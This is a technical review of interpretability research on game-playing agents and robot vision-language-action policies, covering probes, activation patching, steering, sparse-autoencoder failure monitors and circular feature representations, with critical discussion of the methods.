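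They checked the labels by erasing what a group of channels remembered from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute it from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

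They also edited the channels to change the agent's next move, scoring the edits as in the best-case column above. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for the box probe. Editing the agent channels worked in 53.2 percent, compared with 20.7 percent for the agent probe. They conclude that the probes had found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because a probe also puts weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. That is convincing for the agent's direction, but for box direction the error margins overlap, so the probe had already found most of what matters. The earlier scores also came from hard levels, while the new paper uses medium ones unless stated otherwise.

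More importantly, dropping the probes let the researchers follow the plan through the network's weights. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent first activate a few squares next to these objects in the path channels. Other filters, the plan extension kernels, then copy a high value from one square to the next in the channel's direction, working forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker filters add turns by passing the value to a channel for a different direction. Because the filters that extend a route straight are stronger, it continues straight until something blocks it.

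Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The extension filters carry these values back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. If two routes compete at the same square, the channels for the different directions suppress each other until only the strongest stays active. Removing the connections responsible left both routes active. Separate long-term channels store moves for later, for example when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

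This account bears on whether the agent searches, meaning that it makes several plans and chooses the best. Bush and colleagues thought the plan grew in a way that resembled a search from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network scored complete plans against each other, and they leaned, with low confidence, towards the view that it doesn't search. The mechanism found in 2025 partly fits both views, since partial routes compete but no separate component calculates what each is worth. Each step reduces the agent's reward, but the path channels don't encode a route's length, and shorter routes usually win because they connect first.

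The researchers also used the filters to improve the agent. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and on a set of zigzag levels it failed at every size from 16 by 16 up, however many thinking steps it had. Multiplying the extension filters by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25 by 25, and a factor of 1.4 worked on a 40 by 40 level. The agent's original output stage accepts only one board size, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe of 135 parameters, which picked the same move as the original about 78 percent of the time.

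Four other agents trained from different random starting points had the same filters and the same competition between directions. The analysis leaves 21 channels unexplained. A regression on simple features, such as the agent's position and future moves, also predicted the box channels only moderately well, with a correlation of 66.4 percent.

### Sparse autoencoders on game agents

In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on the DRC agent's 32 channel values at each square. The dictionaries were 16 to 64 times as large, and they kept the SAEs that explained over 90 percent of the variance and had features they could interpret. Every interpretable feature already existed as a single channel. For "the agent will move left next", the F1 score was 85.1 percent for the best channel, 85.0 for a linear probe and 76.2 for the SAE feature. On average, SAE features for the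 next move scored 5.9 points lower than the channels. SAE features did about as well as the channels on static things, such as target positions (98.0 percent compared with 97.8).

SAEs are meant to undo superposition, and this network seems to have little of it. It needs to represent a few dozen concepts per square and has 96 channels for them. The network also multiplies its memory by gate values one channel at a time, which may favor keeping each concept in its own channel. Researchers should therefore try single channels before training an SAE on a small policy, but the negative result does not show that SAEs fail on agents in general.

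*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changes the training objective instead. GOHR is the Game of Hidden Rules, in which a player has to work out an unstated rule by making moves. The SAE takes the internal vector h at the point where the agent chooses a move, and training minimizes

‖ĥ − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

The first two terms are the usual ones, for accurate reconstruction and few active features. In the third, ℓ holds the agent's scores for each possible move, and G is a linear layer trained to predict them from the features z. With α = 0.1, a feature that carries information about the move is worth keeping even if it contributes little to reconstruction. This addresses the problem seen in OpenVLA, where accurate reconstructions still lost information the policy needed to act. But predicting the scores from z is a weaker test than running the agent on the reconstruction,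 so the third term doesn't guarantee that the agent would still play well. The term also trains the features to be linked to moves, so finding such a link is weaker evidence about the agent.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) also used board games to test SAEs themselves. It trained SAEs on models that play chess and Othello, at a layer where linear probes could already classify many properties of the board accurately. Because the board's state is known exactly, researchers can check whether the SAE recovers it. These are language models applied to games rather than agents trained on reward, so the results are more informative about SAEs than about policies.

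### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder test than Sokoban because the network is much larger and the opponent also moves. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for concepts that chess players already use, and Schut and colleagues later searched the same system for new concepts that people could learn. More recent work has focused on whether a chess network takes future moves into account.

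*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine searches through many positions, but the study used only the network, which picks a move from one pass over the current position. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 109 million parameters and one token for each of the 64 squares.

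"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" studies the chess network Leela on positions where looking ahead matters. To find them, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing the activation at one square in one layer with the activation from the altered board. If the correct move becomes much less likely, the replaced activation held information the network needed.

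The square the player would move to next, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing its activation in layer 10 cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Among squares with no obvious role, replacing the activation of even the most important one in each puzzle cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50 percent to 37 percent. One attention head often passes information from the square of that later move back to the square of the first move. Zeroing the one weight in this head that links the two squares, out of about 1.5 million attention weights, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles.

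A probe on a subset of the activations predicted the player's best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. The probe is bilinear, meaning it multiplies pairs of activations, so the result is not direct evidence that the network stores a future move along a single direction.

The selection of puzzles limits how far these findings generalize. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 percent in the original set. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues present the work as proof that Leela looks ahead in certain positions, not as a claim about how it usually plays.

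Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though its look-ahead varies strongly from position to position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned priors, the network's general preferences for certain kinds of moves, can override look-ahead. A researcher could therefore decode a future move correctly from the activations and still mispredict what the network will play.

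### What made these networks easier to study

Moves in these games are discrete, so it is simple to check whether an intervention made the agent push a box left, for example. Taufeeque and colleagues could score 24,000 cases automatically. A steered robot may move a few centimeters lower or a little more slowly, so someone has to decide how much of a change counts.

The network also preserves the layout of the board. Convolutional layers keep nearby squares together, and Leela has a token for every square, so a researcher knows roughly where to look for information about a given square. The match is not exact in the DRC agent, where many channels are shifted by a square or two, and Taufeeque and colleagues had to estimate each shift before the labels lined up. Images from a robot's wrist camera have no such fixed layout, because the camera moves with the hand and the same image patch shows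 the bowl at one moment and the table at the next.

Even the agent's plans can be labelled exactly, because the rest of the episode shows what it went on to do. A simulator can also supply exact labels for robots, but a robot's path from a drawer to a plate doesn't divide into categories as naturally as the direction in which a box leaves a given square, which has five possible values.

These game agents also take little compute to run and train. Taufeeque and colleagues could record thousands of pacing cycles, retrain the agent with a different penalty for standing still, and repeat their analysis on four more agents. Few laboratories could retrain a robot policy with billions of parameters just to check whether a feature reappears.

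Network size may matter more than any of these factors. The clearest result comes from a network with 1.3 million parameters that plays one game, where researchers can read the network's plan from single channels. In Leela, which is over 80 times as large, researchers have found parts of a look-ahead mechanism but have no comparable account of how it chooses a move.

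## What probes read from robot policies, and what the policy uses

A probe could predict which box the Sokoban agent would move next, but editing the activations along the probe's direction rarely changed the agent's choice. In robot policies, too, probes can decode information that the network does not act on.

### Object relations in OpenVLA

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, tested whether OpenVLA's activations contain facts such as "the bowl is on the plate". They used the LIBERO-Spatial suite, in which every task is to pick up a particular black bowl and put it on a plate, and collected five successful episodes per task. At each timestep, a program with access to the simulator labeled 224 statements about objects (on, inside, left of, open and so on) and 12 about actions, such as which object the gripper holds and which one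 it should move toward. They trained 66 linear probes, one for each group of statements on the input embeddings and on the output of each of the 32 layers.

On held-out episodes, the probes were over 90 percent accurate for both object relations and actions at most layers. Lu and colleagues had expected object relations to appear in earlier layers than actions, but found no such order.

High accuracy is easy to reach here. Lu and colleagues dropped statements that were true in fewer than 1 percent or more than 99 percent of frames, but they did not balance the rest. If a statement is true in 3 percent of frames, a probe that always answers "no" is right 97 percent of the time. The scenes are also repetitive. Apart from the two black bowls, every object starts in the same place in all ten tasks, and because all the episodes succeeded, the relations change in nearly the same order each time.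 A probe that detected only the task and the stage of the episode could get many labels right. Accuracy also did not differ between early and late layers, which suggests that much of the information comes directly from the camera image, which shows where the bowl is.

The team connected the best probes to DIARC, a rule-based robot control system, which can then flag contradictions, such as a bowl being on the plate and in the drawer at once. These contradictions could come from either probe errors or inconsistent information in the policy, and DIARC can't distinguish the two.

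### Predicting how the scene will change

Reading the current scene from a network that receives a picture of it is not very informative, as Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, point out. They tested whether OpenVLA's activations also predict how the scene will change. They averaged the image embeddings at each timestep into one vector eₜ and trained probes to predict the difference

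Δe = eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ

from the activations at time t, with K set to 1, 3, 10 or 30 timesteps. Predicting eₜ₊ₖ itself would have been too easy, because consecutive frames look almost the same. The data were 400 LIBERO episodes with 66,931 timesteps, and the researchers probed layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 with both linear probes and small nonlinear networks.

The baseline used the same kinds of probe on the embeddings eₜ alone. The best probe on activations beat the best probe on embeddings for every suite and every K, and most of the confidence intervals did not overlap. Molinari and colleagues also shuffled the labels 100 times for each of the 123 probes that explained any of the variance, and every probe did better than its shuffled versions. Another five probes explained none of the variance, and four of these were in layer 30 and predicted one timestep ahead. Results from an earlier checkpoint of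 OpenVLA hint that this predictive ability grows during training.

Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains a world model, an internal model of how the environment changes. The comparison with embeddings suggests that the network has computed something useful for prediction. But the comparison slightly favors the activations, because their result was chosen from more probes, including some that also received the embeddings. The shuffling test is weak evidence, since any real relation between activations and scene changes would pass it.

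Calling this a "world model" also goes beyond what the experiment tests. Much of the change between frames comes from the arm itself, so a probe could do well by detecting which way the arm is about to move. A model useful for planning would have to predict what would happen if the robot acted differently, and these episodes contain only the movements the robot actually made.

The paper's theoretical argument has a similar limitation. Under a fixed policy, each embedding leads to the next, eₜ₊₁ = F(eₜ), where F may be very complicated. Koopman operator theory describes how a measurement g of the embedding changes at each step. The step from g(e) to g(F(e)) is linear in g even when F is not linear in e. Under certain assumptions, and with enough data and features, a linear formula can therefore predict any measurement K steps ahead. This is a reason to expect linear probes to work, but it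 applies to any sufficiently rich set of features, whether or not a policy learned them. A successful probe is therefore weaker evidence about this particular policy.

### Probing an untrained copy

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) compares trained and untrained copies of a version of π0.5 that uses a physical Franka arm to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The probes detected concepts such as whether the hand holds an object or is about to close. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random frame where the concept is true higher than a random frame where it is false. Guessing gives 0.5.

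Probes on the trained vision-language model had a median AUROC of 0.998. On the untrained copy the median was still 0.87, because that copy also receives the camera image and the robot's joint positions. A probe on a VLA's vision-language model can therefore score well even if the model has learned nothing. The difference was much larger for the action expert, where probes scored 0.997 to 0.999 on the trained expert and 0.51 on the untrained one.

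### Editing what the probe found

Linear probes on π0.5 predicted each dimension of the robot's action with an R² of 97 to 98 percent. To test whether the policy uses the directions these probes found, Grant and colleagues removed them from the activations. The probes could then no longer predict anything, which the edit guarantees, and the rollouts failed. They conclude that the policy relies on these directions. That is likely, but this policy is fragile, and removing the same number of random directions might also have broken some rollouts.

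In another test, the activations that best identified a robot's task had little influence on which task it performed. Grant and colleagues applied linear discriminant analysis, a method for separating groups of data, to layer 17 of π0.5's action expert. This identified which of four LIBERO-Goal tasks the policy was performing with 71.9 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The researchers then overwrote the 20 dimensions (of 1,024) that did most to separate the tasks, using values from a different task. The robot still completed its original task every time on three task pairs and 67 percent of the time on a fourth. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the layer keeps the identity of the goal separate from the control of movement.

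Ahmed and colleagues trained SAEs on each token separately and named features by concepts such as "the arm moves in the +x direction next". They then held a feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded activation throughout a rollout. On OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts, raising the share of timesteps with movement in that direction from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent.

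On π0.5, the clamp moved the arm along the right axis but in the opposite direction. Clamping the feature for +x cut the share of timesteps with +x movement from 36 to 6 percent, while clamping random features gave 48 percent. Ahmed and colleagues compared the features with the gradient of the action, the direction in activation space that increases +x movement the fastest. Every direction they had chosen because it predicted +x movement, including those from probes trained with labels, pointed slightly against the gradient, with cosines between −0.08 and −0.26. The features most aligned with the gradient were mostly labeled −x, although they predicted it poorly. Clamping one of them raised +x movement to 100 percent of timesteps, but no rollout succeeded.

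They attribute the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions. The refinement process may provide a more specific explanation, which their experiments don't test. The action expert works by correcting a noisy draft of the action, so part of its activation describes the current draft. If the draft already points toward +x, the final action is likely to as well, but less correction toward +x is needed. Artificially raising the signal for a +x draft could therefore make the expert correct in the other direction. On the physical robot, 57 to 59 percent of the variance in the expert's activations at the last refinement step was a copy of the action it was generating. Whatever the cause, steering along the direction found by a probe that predicts a movement nearly perfectly can produce the opposite movement.

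### Instructions that policies encode but often don't need

The written instruction is a good test case because researchers can change it alone and see whether the robot's behavior changes. Grant and colleagues tried six kinds of prompt: the correct one, an empty one, a negated one, one that describes how to move, one that names a different object, and one that changes partway through the episode. They report that a linear probe on the late layers distinguishes them with over 99 percent accuracy on every model that takes language, although their results table gives the figure only for π0.5 (99.3 percent).

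Grant and colleagues cite this result to argue that the models' language grounding is intact and that the problem lies later, in how they generate actions. The result is weaker evidence than it sounds. An empty prompt has no words and a negated one contains "don't", so a probe can separate them even if the network hasn't connected any word to an object in the scene. To support the argument, a probe would have to identify which object in the image the instruction refers to, including in scenes where the instruction is the only clue.

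The behavior of the policies tells us more. The table shows success with an empty prompt, with success under the correct instruction in brackets.

| Model | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 31.6% (91.0%) | 5.8% (92.6%) | 55.0% (91.0%) | 56.6% (86.4%) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.0% (100%) | 12.0% (98.0%) | 58.0% (92.0%) | – |
| X-VLA | 60.0% (100%) | 10.0% (94.0%) | 48.0% (98.0%) | – |
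| GR00T N1.5 | 70.0% (93.0%) | 0.0% (97.0%) | – | 67.0% (83.0%) |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% (89.2%) | – | – | – |

All ten tasks in the LIBERO-Goal suite share the same scene, so the image doesn't show which one to do. Always performing the same task would succeed 10 percent of the time, and no model did much better. In LIBERO-Object the scene differs between tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction. Grant and colleagues conclude that language matters only when the scene doesn't determine the goal.

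SmolVLA doesn't fit this rule. With an empty prompt, it failed all 500 attempts on LIBERO-Object, although the scene shows what to do. It also failed all 12 attempts with a single word or an irrelevant sentence, but succeeded in 11 of 12 with the true instruction. A different SmolVLA checkpoint, trained on the MetaWorld benchmark, had a success rate of 82.0 percent on the easy tasks without an instruction and 85.0 percent with one. Since both checkpoints have the same architecture, the need for an instruction must depend partly on the training data.

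An empty prompt is also unlike anything in the training data, so the policy might fail because the unusual input disrupted it rather than because it lacked information about the goal. The figures for π0.5 and SmolVLA come from 500 episodes each, but all 50 episodes of a task began from the same starting position, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

π0.5 also completed the task in 96.7 percent of 30 trials when the prompt told it not to, compared with 86.7 percent with the normal instruction. That is 29 successes against 26, a difference that could easily be chance. It is clear that the negation had no effect, but "do not put the bowl on the plate" still contains the whole original instruction. A policy trained to imitate successful demonstrations has had little reason to learn what "not" means. The result shows a failure to process negation, but it doesn't show that the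 policy ignores the rest of the sentence.

The object's name may matter less than other parts of the instruction. Grant and colleagues changed the name without changing the scene and measured where π0.5's gripper ended up. On LIBERO-Object, the name explained 5.7 percent of the variance in the final position over 220 episodes, about what chance would produce with 11 names. On LIBERO-Goal, it explained 1.6 percent over 180 episodes. The test on LIBERO-Spatial had only 60 episodes and was inconclusive (p = 0.067). They conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to start the task but doesn't use the name to decide where to go.

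Yet the policy uses some information in the instruction, since its success on LIBERO-Goal depends on it. With the instruction replaced by filler words, π0.5 completed the chosen LIBERO-Goal task in 12 of 150 episodes. When Grant and colleagues added a single direction at the instruction's positions in layer 2 of the vision-language model, it succeeded in 113, compared with 6 for a random direction and 139 for the real instruction. They computed the direction from the difference that the real instruction makes, so the test shows that the policy acts on this information when there is no conflicting instruction, but not that the direction would override one. The same approach failed on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language model and action expert.

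### Where the instruction affects the action expert

Success rates show whether an instruction matters but not where in the network it has its effect. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the responsible layers in the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later version of the GR00T N1.5 model. They used 10,000 timesteps from recorded demonstrations of long LIBERO tasks and altered the instructions in five ways:

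- replacing a noun or verb with a synonym;
- replacing it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple";
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right";
- replacing an object with one that isn't in the scene;
- deleting the instruction.

For each altered instruction they ran the policy and measured its flow-matching loss, which is the squared error between the correction that the action expert predicts and the one that would lead to the demonstrated action. They then repeated the run but replaced the output of one layer's attention step with its value under the original instruction. This is activation patching, and its effect is

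effect = loss(altered run with one original activation) − loss(altered run)

A large negative value means that the restored activation brought the prediction closer to the demonstration, so the layer carries information from the instruction that the policy uses. Each layer needs its own run, which is slow. The researchers therefore first estimated the effects with attribution patching, which needs only three passes for all layers together:

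effect ≈ (original activation − altered activation) · gradient of the loss

The estimate is accurate when the loss changes almost linearly between the two activations. It was accurate for GR00T N1.7, where the estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. In four layers of π0.5, the estimated effect of reversing a direction was small and positive (0.0002 to 0.0013), but the exact effect was large and negative (−0.05 to −0.35).

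This matters for the findings about π0.5, some of which rest on the estimates. In these estimates, the instruction has its strongest effects in the first few layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12, and changing a verb matters slightly more than changing a noun. The weak effect of nouns fits what Grant and colleagues found when they swapped object names, but the estimates alone don't establish it. Exact patching of selected layers supports the conclusion that early layers matter most.

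The evidence for GR00T N1.7 is more reliable. Instructions have most of their effect in roughly the first ten of its 32 layers. Reversing a direction has the largest effect, especially in layers 3, 5 and 7. Replacing an object's name with the name of something not in the scene has almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym, which suggests that the action expert doesn't react specifically to instructions it can't carry out.

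The effects in GR00T N1.7 also rise and fall in a regular pattern across its layers. The layers alternate between attending to the vision-language model and to the action tokens, and only every fourth layer attends to the language tokens. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect this design causes the pattern, but call this a hypothesis because the two models also differ in other ways.

A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares two sets of activations by checking whether inputs that are similar to one another in one set are also similar in the other. Reversing a direction in GR00T N1.7 had a large effect on the loss but hardly changed the CKA. Deleting the instruction changed both. A small change in the activations can therefore have a large effect on the action, as when a tiny reconstruction error in the wrong place stops OpenVLA. This is a reason not to judge how much a policy depends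 on language by how much its activations change.

The signs of these effects are confusing, however. By the paper's formula, a useful layer should have a negative effect, because restoring its activation should reduce the loss. But Wulff and Cangelosi treat negative estimates in the last layers as unusual, and suggest that later layers compensate for the altered instruction. The size of an effect is probably more reliable than its sign.

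The study also measures everything against the original demonstration, so if the instruction changes from "left" to "right" and the policy correctly goes right, its loss increases just as it would if the policy had become unstable. Wulff and Cangelosi say their results show where language influences the action, but not whether the policy interprets it correctly. They ran no rollouts, so it is unknown whether these effects would change what the robot does. The long LIBERO tasks may also understate the role of language, because π0.5 completes over half of them with no instruction.

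### Detecting failure during a rollout

The most practical use of probes is to warn that a robot is about to fail or has started to. This only requires activations that correlate with failure, whether or not the policy uses the information the probes find, and several results suggest that activations do correlate with failure. Grant and colleagues report that probes on OpenVLA-OFT predicted success with an AUROC of 0.97, and probes on GR00T N1.5 with 96.4 percent accuracy, though these figures don't show how early in a rollout the probes can predict the outcome.

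Researchers have built detectors on this basis. Ahmed and colleagues cite SAFE, which Gu and colleagues used in 2025 to show that a VLA's activations contain information about whether a task is failing. They also cite VLA-FAIL, a 2026 detector by Seligmann and colleagues for fine-tuned VLAs, and Probe-Act, a 2026 method that uses probes to help a policy recover. They object that most detectors output a single score, so an operator learns that something is wrong but not what. Their own method, MIND, is meant to provide both.

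MIND starts with a per-token SAE on a middle layer of the policy, with four times as many features as the layer has dimensions. The researchers choose the concepts in advance, some about the current state ("the bowl is grasped") and some about the next action ("the gripper closes next"). A simulator labels every frame with these concepts. On the physical robot, the labels come from joint sensors and from software that tracks objects in the camera images. MIND names a feature after a concept if the concept is true at least 90 percent of the times the feature fires, and the feature fires on at least 5 percent of the cases where the concept is true.

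At each timestep, the monitor records five numbers for every named feature: whether it is on, the share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was on, and how often it recently switched on or off. A logistic model turns all of these into a score:

sₜ = w·zₜ + w₀

where zₜ contains the recorded numbers. For training, the researchers need to know when each failed episode started to fail. They choose the earlier of two moments: the last time the robot dropped the object, and the time by which 90 percent of successful episodes had reached a stage that the failed one never reached. Frames after this onset count as failure, frames from successful episodes count as success, and the earlier frames of failed episodes are left out. The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. The threshold allows false alarms in about 5 percent of the successful training episodes.

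These labels include dropped objects, which Jin and colleagues' keyframes can miss when the arm keeps moving in a straight line. But someone has to define the stages of each task and provide a way to label them.

Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND with a monitor trained in the same way on the raw activations. The table gives each monitor's AUROC on held-out episodes and, in brackets, the share of successful episodes that triggered a false alarm. LingBot-VLA is another robot policy with a separate action expert.

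| Policy and test | Raw activations | Named features | Best alternative using named features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) | 0.93 (9%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) | 0.97 (2%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) | – |
| LingBot-VLA, ringing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) | – |
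| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) | – |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) | 0.84 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) | 0.70 (13%) |

The named features detect failures about as well as the raw activations, and their confidence intervals overlap in most rows. As with language models, an SAE adds little accuracy over a simpler method, so its value must come from its explanations. The last column somewhat overstates performance on the real robot, because the researchers chose the winning variant after comparing scores on 8 successes and 11 or 14 failures. They had specified all the variants in advance, but the winner differed between the two tasks.

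The alarms usually come after the failure has begun, so "detection" is a better word than "prediction". In π0.5's LIBERO tasks, the median delay after onset was 10 timesteps for the named features, 25 for the raw activations, and 158 for a simple time rule that sounds an alarm when an episode has lasted longer than 95 percent of successful ones. On OpenVLA, the delay was 17 to 28 timesteps for the named features and 49 to 148 for the time rule. This large gain over the time rule is the best argument for looking inside the policy, though a rule that watched the gripper and the arm's position might close some of the gap.

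On two of the OpenVLA suites, 29 to 38 percent of the alarms from raw activations came before the onset, compared with 7 to 21 percent for the combined monitor on named features. Ahmed and colleagues count this in favor of the named features, arguing that an early alarm responds to differences between episodes instead of to the failure. But the onset is often a deadline that most successful episodes meet. A robot may have gone wrong well before it, so some early alarms could be the warnings an operator would want most.

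**New tasks and new layouts.** For OpenVLA, the team trained the monitor on nine tasks of a suite at 12 starting positions, then tested it on the other eight positions and on the tenth task. The scores combine both tests, so they don't show how well the monitor works on a new task. The simulated π0.5 test used new object positions but the same four tasks. The researchers had to move objects by up to 13 cm and rotate them to get enough failures, since the policy otherwise almost always succeeded.

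Failure detection was much worse on the physical arm, where the main monitors' intervals include chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the operator, who ended failed attempts about two seconds after they went wrong. Only 9 to 14 percent of the frames in those attempts show the failure, compared with 64 to 66 percent on OpenVLA, where failed episodes run until the time limit. To test whether the small number of attempts could be responsible, they trained OpenVLA monitors on equally few episodes, and the median AUROC was still 0.86 to 1.00.

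That comparison is convincing, but it also shows that the simulation scores near 1.00 come partly from episodes in which the robot spends most of its time visibly failing. The LingBot-VLA results are much lower, but they are closer to a test of early warning because the researchers scored only the first six or eight frames. In the pot task, 58 of the 91 failures happened after both arms had grasped the pot, later than any frame the monitor received.

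On the pot-and-lid task, the best real-robot monitor raised an alarm in 8 of the 11 failed attempts and 1 of the 8 successful ones. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator intervened, and the operator took about two seconds to react, so the alarm came roughly when the attempt went wrong. On the cup task, the best monitor detected all the attempts that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first.

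### Explaining an alarm

Because the score is a weighted sum, its distance from the average successful frame splits exactly into one term per recorded number:

sₜ − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zₜ,ⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Adding up the terms for all features with the same name gives each concept's contribution to the alarm. In one failed OpenVLA episode, the alarm came 32 timesteps after the onset. Features for the decision to close the gripper contributed 30 percent, and the inactivity of features that are normally always on contributed 32 percent. No feature for a grasped bowl had fired. Using only this record, the language model Qwen2.5-7B then wrote a short description stating that the policy had decided to close the gripper five times without a lasting grasp.

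The exact split works only for the linear score, so it does not apply to the most accurate monitors. For π0.5 in LIBERO, the reported AUROC of 0.991 comes from a decision-tree model, and the best OpenVLA scores come from a combination that includes one.

The written diagnoses were often wrong. According to the simulator's record, the language model named the right type of failure for 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA episodes, and a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. On π0.5 in simulation, the model was right for 33 percent of detected failures and the rule for 36 percent. On the real robot, the model was right for 3 of the 8 pot-and-lid failures that the researchers could score, often confusing a lid the hand never grasped with one it failed to place. On the cup task, it described only one or two of the 8 successful attempts as normal. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to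 the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages that would separate these failures.

When the SAE feature for a concept such as "grasped" never fires, the policy may still represent that concept in a form the SAE didn't capture. MIND, however, describes such concepts as ones the policy did not represent. A feature can be named after a concept while firing in only 5 percent of the cases where the concept is true, so its silence is weak evidence that the policy doesn't represent the concept. On the real robot, linear probes found every concept in both parts of π0.5, with median AUROCs above 0.99, while the SAE at the last instruction token of the vision-language model had features for only 14 concepts in one task and 6 in the other. The SAEs for π0.5 in simulation also left about a quarter of the variance unexplained.

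The evidence is stronger for the features that do fire. Ahmed and colleagues tested each feature's name on episodes they hadn't used to choose it, and on OpenVLA neither single neurons nor random directions passed the same test. They attribute the many memorized features that Swann and colleagues found to averaging over tokens and naming features by hand. But their own counts don't contradict the earlier result. In each OpenVLA suite, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features, out of a dictionary of 16,384, kept their names at new starting positions. That is less than half a percent, close to the share of general features that Swann and colleagues found in OpenVLA. The two counts use different criteria, and a feature could be general without matching any concept on the list. A few dozen reliable features may still be enough for a monitor.

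## Concepts that need more than one direction

Suppose a network stores a joint angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle of radius one. Then 0° is (1, 0) and 90° is (0, 1), and the steering vector that moves the first to the second is their difference, (−1, 1). At 180° the network holds (−1, 0), and adding the same vector gives (−2, 1) instead of (0, −1), the point for 270°. The new point is more than twice as far from the center as it should be. A later layer that read only its angle would get about 153°, so an edit meant to add 90° would have subtracted about 27°.

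A single linear probe can't recover a joint angle θ over the full circle when the activations encode it as cos θ and sin θ. The probe's output, w₁ cos θ + w₂ sin θ + c, rises over half the circle and falls over the other half, so almost every output matches two angles. Two probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine, recover the angle together. One direction is nearly enough if the joint moves only a little, since sin θ stays within 5 percent of the straight line θ (in radians) up to 30° from zero. At 90°, sin θ is 36 percent below that line.

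One remedy is to rotate the activation within the plane of the circle instead of adding a vector, as *Angular Steering* (2025) proposes for language models. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) recommends controlling the activation's angle and length separately.

### Several straight directions or one curve

A concept can need more than one direction without being curved. The position of a robot's hand has three coordinates, and a network could store them along three straight directions. A probe could read each direction, and a vector could shift it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) separates the two cases by defining a feature with several dimensions as reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. An angle on a circle is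 irreducible because its cosine limits what its sine can be.

Engels and colleagues found circular representations of the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then tested whether language models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving the activation to another day's point on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

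It is less clear that the space between the days means anything. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering along a smooth curve through the seven days changed the model's output smoothly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that this holds only in layers close to the output. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They also moved the activation halfway to the next day and asked the model for the time of a train. The predicted hour shifted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the ring shifted it by one to two hours. They conclude that the ring is seven separate states arranged in a circle. Days of the week are discrete, so a continuous quantity might behave differently,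 but a smooth curve through a network's activations does not establish that the network represents the values between the points.

### Why an SAE covers a curve with many features

An SAE could represent the circle exactly with four features that point to 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, with at most two active at a time. But the training objective favors adding more. To rebuild the point at 45°, the SAE needs two of these features with a strength of 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total. A fifth feature that points to 45° can rebuild it alone with a strength of 1. This lowers the sparsity penalty, and under a fixed limit on active features it allows another feature to be active. The same argument then applies at 22.5°, and so on.

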